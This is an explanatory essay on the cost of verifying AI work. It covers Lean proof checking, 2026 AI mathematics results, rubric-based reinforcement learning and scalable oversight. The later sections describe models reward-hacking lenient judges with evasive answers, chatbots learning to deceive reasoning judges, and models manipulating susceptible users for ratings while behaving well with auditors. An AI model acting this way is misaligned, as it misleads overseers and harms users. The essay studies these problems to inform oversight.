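One way to prove B is to prove both A and "if A, then B". The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks both proofs and checks that A is the same statement in each. Each proof breaks down into smaller ones in the same way, until only axioms and definitions remain. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

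Only the kernel has to be right for a proof to be trusted, whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model, and even if the proof began as a lucky guess. Lean's creator points out in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with other programs. This is a useful precaution, because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

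The false-positive rate is therefore close to zero, which matters most where right answers are rare. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and that almost all of them are wrong. If one claim in a thousand is right, and the check has a 5% false-positive rate, only 2% of the claims that pass are right, as in the earlier table. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, the share is 99.9%, so the author's reputation hardly matters.

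Running Lean's kernel took little compute long before 2026. Most of the effort went into writing a proof in enough detail for the kernel to check, and language models can now do much of that writing. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. AI has thus lowered F in the formula F/n + c, where c was already small.

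### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's last theorem. With the letters changed, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
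```

In words, the statement is that xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ for any natural numbers x, y, z and k with k at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should have included the condition that x and y are greater than 0.

Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would probably come to light. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had also required x to be larger than z, the statement would be true for an obvious reason, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of something that isn't Fermat's last theorem. (Tan's model exploited gaps like this in its Dafny specifications.)

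Two lines are enough here because Mathlib, a shared library that human experts have checked, already defines numbers and powers. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 further lines when Buzzard wrote in November. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI.

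Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that misses a group, since the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that covers extra groups, because the theorem would still be true but would say less. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but expect one done poorly to do lasting damage.

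### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

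About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. But among 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but for many of the papers, nobody had run all the necessary tests by mid-November.

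Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean's value because a single mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of being in a paper without Lean code.

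The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The statement, by contrast, takes one line, and experts had vetted it as part of Mathlib. Every zero of the zeta function must have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks that followed. By that evening, all 175,187 files had compiled and two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

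If renting a thread costs 5 cents an hour, those two runs cost about $1.85 and 17 cents, not counting the compiling. GDPval's reviewers cost $86 to check one piece of office work. But the mathematical check needs a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes.

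In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Formal proofs show that, assuming set theory, two of the checkers never accept a false proof. The checks ran on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. The verdict therefore required no trust in Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

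On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note that readers using AI models had reported problems.

Readers therefore found fault with ordinary proofs about as quickly as Lean users accepted a formal one. But one serious error is enough to sink a proof, whereas accepting it means being confident in every step. If AI models find no error in a 940-page draft, they may have missed one. (Developers are also training models to grade informal proofs, with less certain verdicts.)

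Knowing for certain that a result is correct does not show whether it is useful. For example, a Lean proof might show that a new algorithm needs fewer steps than the usual one on large enough data sets. The new algorithm may still be slower on every data set anyone has, and an engineer would have to test for that separately.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared the Lean and written proofs of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that they don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

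### Solving problems and understanding them

Torres also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas in Alpöge's proof will take years. Ten weeks before the proof's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI would separate solutions from understanding. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

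The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems is thus "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and a company that pursues solutions ever faster may damage the understanding they used to indicate. The medallists are also concerned about students, who develop their skills on problems suggested by their supervisors, and about credit for earlier work.

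Credit is a separate question from correctness. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), OpenAI responds to critics by saying that it takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and meets the usual standards. Lean can help show that the results are correct, but it can't check whether a paper cites the right people.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agrees that there is a crisis but declined to sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's last theorem at about the age of 11, but discovering something about sequences of differences that made later lessons much easier to understand. This supports the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. Gowers disagrees with them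 about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and Gowers doesn't want to call either group wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. On this view, formally verified machine proofs add to what mathematicians can use. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. Doğan writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good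 at producing what universities reward.

Nguyen is right about people who only need to know that a theorem is true. Someone who relies on a result to design an algorithm loses little if nobody can explain the proof. But none of these replies gives a faster way to judge understanding. Even if AI learns to write excellent explanations, a person still has to spend time studying an explanation to test whether it helps them understand the theorem.

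### How a conference rations its reviewers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide how to spend that time. Its organisers explain in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and adopted new rules as an experiment:

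- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and every submission is public.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors must disclose substantial use of AI, and reviewers may use AI if the authors consent.

The video makes authors do part of the work of showing that they understand their paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets them use AI to prepare slides but requires a human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A talk is still imperfect evidence of understanding, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, and someone who understands the work may present it badly.

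The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, more than the organisers' estimate even with the limit in place. A limit on each author does little to limit the total, because 333 people with five papers each could account for all of them. Easy proof checking probably isn't the main reason for the growth. STOC's organisers note that ICLR, a machine-learning conference where proof assistants are little used, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. Papers have become easier to write whether or not a machine can check them.

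The same caution applies to crediting Lean with AI's progress in mathematics. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, and developers had already been training models on mathematics problems with known answers. Easy checks of correctness helped automation by giving models answers to practise against and by letting mathematicians use Lean to accept a proof that none of them could read. These checks did not make it easier to judge whether a result matters or whether its author understands it. At 25 minutes each, the STOC videos would take about 694 hours to watch once, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. By comparison, the faster of Sutherland's two checkers took less than five minutes to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

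## Can AI be trained on work that has no cheap check?

No proof assistant can check medical advice, a short story or an author's understanding of a theorem. But reinforcement learning only needs a score for each attempt, and developers already use another language model to supply one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the released models whose developers used written grading criteria in training or in preparing data.

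### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).
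3. The model being trained writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A cheap judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.
5. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, as it does when the scores come from unit tests.

In the version that worked best, the judge read an AI-written rubric and gave one overall mark out of 10. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. Training with the same kind of mark but no rubric gave 23.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so AI can write the rubrics, but the score fell to 32.0% when it wrote them without a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge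 scores highly.

### How a blind spot becomes a target

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain while on blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has three criteria:

- warns that ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective (1.0)
- names a safer painkiller and its maximum dose (0.7)
- suggests asking a pharmacist (0.3)

The judge mistakenly gives credit to any answer that mentions the right topic, even if the answer makes no definite claim. The model writes four answers. Two contain only the warning. The third is evasive. It says that mixing ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets is an important subject, that other painkillers come in various doses, and that a pharmacist can help. The fourth is only about stretching.

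| Answer | Correct score | Correct advantage | Judge's score | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning (two answers) | 0.50 | +0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.15 | −0.63 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Stretching | 0 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.41 |

Correct marking would make the evasive answer less likely, but with this judge it is the only answer that training encourages. Evasion also works on every other question, so training reinforces it far more often than any medical fact. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking then means raising the score through the bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

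In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly examined the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, the share of these new credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The errors were split roughly evenly between crediting a multi-part criterion that was only partly met, treating an unstated point as stated, and accepting something only loosely related. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

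A better judge can't make up for something missing from the rubric. The panel rated the model trained with the stronger judge above the original model on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but rated the original higher on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, probably because listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, who paid a builder only for speed, had the same problem.

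### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less effective. They used a cheap judge for training and tracked progress with another that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. Their remedy was to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would work every time. Across models of three sizes, this raised the expensive judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But it didn't stop the decline. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

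Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add criteria over time instead. They first showed that fiction also has a generation–verification gap, meaning that a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. A small model wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2 rated these winners above the model's ordinary stories more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

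They then used a frozen copy of the model as the judge in its own training. Training on a single criterion, such as plot, improved stories overall for about 100 steps and then made them worse, so the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, though the model had only 4 billion parameters and so started from a low baseline. On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The method used the same 13 general criteria for every question and did slightly better than training with a separate rubric for each.

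That saves preparation but adds work to each check. Comparing eight answers in pairs takes 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 for all 13, while giving each answer one overall score takes eight judgments.

### Judges that reason first

A judge model can give its mark immediately or reason in writing first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a strong model mark sample answers, trained smaller models to predict its marks, and used those models as judges to train chatbots. Finally, the strong model marked the chatbots.

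Chatbots trained by the judges that answered immediately got higher and higher scores in training, but after a while their scores from the strong model fell. Chatbots trained by the reasoning judges scored high both in training and with the strong model. Running the reasoning judges took as many processors as the training itself.

But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the chatbots trained by reasoning judges had learned to deceive judges. One of these chatbots beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by a different model. A high mark from a second, stronger judge is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it seems, and the same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' results. Motwani and colleagues provide better evidence because they used human readers. Developers still use reasoning judges. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026),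 for example, describes a released model trained with a reasoning judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference and penalises excessive length.

### Learning to check informal proofs

A proof in ordinary prose is either right or wrong, but no simple program can tell which. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write such proofs and to find faults in them:

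1. Mathematicians score sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier model learns to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
2. A second model checks that the faults are real, because the verifier could otherwise invent faults and still predict the right score. With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
3. A proof-writing model learns from the verifier's scores. It also has to assess its own proof, and accuracy counts towards its reward.

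If the answer is in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The model scores 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. If the proof is worthless, it scores 0.24 for accurately describing the faults and 0 for claiming success. This scoring favors solving the problem, but it also gives the model an incentive to report failure when it can't.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the verifier read each new proof many times and the second model checked any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if the second model confirmed enough of these reports, and full marks if it confirmed none. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

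The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs, so the score didn't depend on the system's own verifier. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. Computing had replaced most of the time an expert would have spent reading. But the verifier first learned from experts who could tell good proofs from bad ones, and it would have learned any systematic mistake they shared.

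### Waiting for the real result

A developer can also train a model without a judge by rewarding it for real-world results. For example, a company could have a model write several sales emails, send them to different customers, wait for the orders and reward the model for the emails that sold the most. A laboratory could do the same with experiments the model proposes.

Sales results involve no judge for the AI to deceive, but they are noisy. Suppose one email sells to 2.2% of customers and another to 2.0%. If each goes to 1,000 customers, the worse email will get at least as many orders as the better one about 40% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 56,000 customers per email. Training can tolerate noisy comparisons if it has many of them, but a thousand updates that each wait a week for orders would take 19 years.

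A real outcome can also be the wrong measure. A misleading email may sell more than an honest one, so sales are only a proxy if the company also cares about its customers' trust. Training a model to predict sales from past records would remove the wait for real results, but it would again mean relying on a judge that misses some flaws.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing has corrected mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology. Training AI with outcomes as rewards would probably also work best in fields where hypotheses are easy to test.

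### Does practice on checkable work carry over?

The methods so far all try to score the difficult task itself. Developers could instead train models on many tasks that are easy to check and hope that the skills carry over to the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with plausible numbers. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers extend it from competition mathematics to code and many other tasks.

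Amodei reported already seeing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He had a little doubt about whether models could plan a mission to Mars, make a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or write a novel. Patel objected that if models generalised as people do, it would matter less which tasks were checkable. Amodei conceded that skills might carry over only partly.

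Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this in a controlled comparison. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward:

| Training | Mathematics score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects, with answers checked | 77.6 | 35.1 |
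| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to give orderly answers, since the model had no earlier training as a chatbot. Training on checkable questions from many subjects helped a little more. But another model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored only 30.3 on conversation, so more of the same training didn't close the gap. In the other direction, the model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, although its reward model was never given a correct answer.

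Other studies find that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), training on mathematics improved coding and training on code improved mathematics, but neither helped with reasoning that depends on specialised knowledge. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 coding tasks raised scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points, apparently because the model had learned "a way of finishing work". That habit might help in other jobs, but all six benchmarks were about coding.

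Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training explains AI's improvement at writing better than practice on mathematics does, though people who expect skills to carry over sometimes cite that improvement as evidence. They describe writing as a fuzzy task that is still easy to supervise, because people can judge it fairly reliably. Developers could therefore train models on it using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own drafts. Yin and colleagues' results mostly support this explanation, since the largest gains in conversation came from rewarding conversation.

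On this view, a model's good writing is weak evidence of how it will do on tasks that people misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. A developer could train a model on something easier to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn nothing useful about honesty, and nobody can tell whether the skill carried over unless they can grade the new experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying whether skills carry over by using tasks that only experts can grade, or finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen.

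### When attempts are too poor to grade

Some tasks may look impossible to check only because AI is still bad at them. In August 2026, an AI safety researcher published a small experiment to support this claim. The researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing a 2018 experiment in which two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a small neural network. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

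Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly on a pass-or-fail test. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders instead of the hardest code. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely succeeded.

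Simple arithmetic shows how steady progress can look sudden. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all of them is that probability to the 14th power:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The researcher also concludes that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with automatic rewards. The attempts were so far from correct that a check could barely have told them apart. Once models wrote partly working versions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. This is consistent with GRPO, in which a model learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores.

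However, this was a single task, most of it was programming, and one person chose the requirements. The 2018 experiment had already been published, so the researcher knew what a correct version should contain, and the models may have seen descriptions of it in training. Nobody could write such a list of requirements for a research idea whose value won't be clear for ten years. This result shows that poor attempts can hide a workable check, but not how often one exists.

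### How much of the cost is fixed?

Of the costs of checking, expertise is the easiest to reduce through investment. A rubric or a trained verifier lets developers reuse an expert's judgement thousands of times, and AI can now write the rubric. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that more work is checkable than it seems if one counts the parts of a task separately. For example, a developer may be able to check a research report's sources and calculations even if nobody can yet say whether its main idea is good.

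Better models also reduce the cost of checking, because they make fewer mistakes as judges and, as workers, produce attempts good enough to grade. But they can raise it too, because their remaining errors are harder to find. A check can also become less reliable during training. In medicine, Yang and colleagues' cheap judge was a useful guide for about 240 steps and then became misleading, although the questions hadn't changed. The cost of a reliable verdict therefore depends on how hard a model has trained against the check, as well as on the task. Having the expensive judge mark one answer in twenty would double the cost of judging, but it could help developers see when to stop training.

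Money helps less with delay, because a ten-year outcome takes ten years to observe and any earlier verdict is only a prediction. It also can't settle differences of taste, which remained among GDPval's graders and remain in fiction, where Motwani and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on only 70.8% of comparisons.

The cost of checking is hardest to reduce where human judgement is systematically wrong. Rubrics and trained verifiers are both built from answers or scores that people believed were good, so spending more on them would mostly produce cheaper checks that repeat the same mistakes.

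## Is checking easier than doing when the worker may mislead the checker?

Many plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that people can judge work they could not have produced. If they can, human judgement might keep up with AI systems for a long time. The assumption is most doubtful when training has taught a system what its judges like.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." They meant that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If so, a person could train an AI system to do a task by rating its results, without knowing how to do the task.

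They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions. If someone says that 8,051 is not a prime number, checking the bare answer takes as much work as finding it. They suggested asking for an explanation too, such as "It equals 83 × 97", which takes only a moment to check.

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is easier than doing. Leike's examples include spectators who can tell who is ahead in a chess game they could not play, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could not build. The most precise example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

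Agreement of 77% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and at 77% agreement the second committee would still reject 46% of the papers that the first accepts. The agreement rate also doesn't measure flaws that both committees miss.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argues from similar experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

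### Flaws nobody looks for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such examples are a biased sample, because people mostly buy and delegate things that are easy to check. A check also finds only the kinds of problem it was designed to find. Someone choosing a phone compares screens and cameras but doesn't notice a battery that will swell in two years. Leike concedes the point for food supplements, where buyers can't measure what is in a pill and low-quality products often flood the market.

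Wentworth adds that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

Authors can also stay within what they understand. A programmer can build from simple, familiar parts, but a buyer checking a contractor's code has to follow whatever choices the contractor made. Leike accepts that if a reviewer doesn't dare run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that coding agents are reversing the old intuition that checking is easier than doing, since they produce complex programs easily and reliable checking has become the harder problem.

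### What complexity theory supports

Both sides appeal to complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly.

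For example, do any of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 59 add up to 101? Trial and error can take up to 63 attempts, one for each possible selection, while checking the certificate 23 + 31 + 47 takes two additions. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking a certificate takes at most 59 additions.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic counterpart, long considered a "warmup" for P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, describe rumors of unpublished results.

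Even a proof that P ≠ NP would only partly support the optimists' view that checking is easier than doing. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the proof would show that checking is easier than solving for some of those problems. Most jobs that people delegate come with no guarantee that the results are quick to check.

A claim of the opposite kind is that no selection of the same six numbers adds up to 102. A single selection that does would refute it, but the obvious way to confirm it is to try all 63 possible selections. Nobody knows whether claims of this form always have short certificates, but most experts expect that they don't.

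"This program has no hidden flaw" is a claim of the same form, because it covers every input. Here is a program that should charge every account a fee of 25:

```
def fee(account):
    if scramble(account) == SECRET:
        return 0
    return 25
```

Suppose account numbers are 64 bits long and scramble is a cryptographic function, easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A dishonest author picks a friend's account, scrambles its number and stores the result as SECRET, so the friend never pays. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding that account, and trying every number at a billion a second would take 585 years. A reviewer who reads the code sees an odd line but can't tell whether any account triggers it. Once somebody reveals the account number, running the code on it once proves the flaw.

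*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) finds the same effect for programs that translate one problem into another. Checking such a program means deciding whether it works on every input, and having to cover every input makes this harder than solving the problems themselves.

Wentworth's example is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. When the worker and the checker face the same question, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the answer and solve the problem. But here, as is typical of delegation, they face different questions, because the worker only has to produce some program that stops and the checker has to judge whichever program it receives.

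### Sending work back

Christiano's best reply is that a buyer who can't tell whether a program will stop can return it and ask for one where the answer is obvious. The fee program, for example, passes at a glance without its odd line. The buyer can also demand a proof. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make this idea precise by showing that finding a true statement about what a program does is harder than checking one that somebody else supplies.

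This works, but it means the buyer has to reject some good work. Leike imagines a model whose code relies on a certain number being prime, which the model can guess reliably but can't prove. The overseer has to throw the code out even if the guess is right, and use something slower.

Christiano also argues that an overseer needs only a reasonable chance of catching misconduct. Whether that is enough depends on how often the worker must cheat. If a review catches one fraud in ten, an accountant who steals every month has a 92% chance of being caught within two years, but a worker who needs to succeed only once has a 90% chance of getting away with it.

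Christiano points out that confirming a reported flaw is much easier than finding it. He found that laypeople could fairly quickly recognise the tricks in several entries to a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent, once someone pointed them out. An overseer could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws. Wentworth answers that flaws too subtle to recognise would not turn up among known examples, so their absence proves little. Christiano responds by proposing to test the question in software, where someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. That would settle disputes about reported flaws, but even a long list of repaired flaws wouldn't show that none remain.

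### Honest mistakes and selected ones

The reason work is wrong matters more here than in earlier sections, because the worker may be trying to mislead the checker. *Odds Law* (2026) distinguishes two error rates for a check: how often it accepts wrong work on average, and how often it accepts wrong work from a producer who looks for whatever it will accept.

Suppose there are 100 ways to get a task wrong, and a reviewer recognises 95 of them. If an honest worker's mistakes are spread evenly across all 100, 5% get through. If a worker who wants to mislead the reviewer makes only the five kinds of mistake the reviewer misses, all of them get through. When half of each worker's output is wrong, about 95% of the accepted work is right with the honest worker, but only 50% with the misleading one, even though the task, the reviewer and the time spent checking are the same.

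For Lean's kernel, both rates are close to zero. Human reviewers and trained reward models offer no such guarantee.

Training that rewards approval can teach a worker to mislead the checker even if the worker doesn't intend to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models trained with simulated users reliably learned to manipulate them for good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

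Training models to sound warm, a milder way of pleasing people, can also do harm. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained this way had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated false beliefs.

### An experiment with human evaluators

The best-known test on real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

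The rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study each wrote only two or three simple tests.

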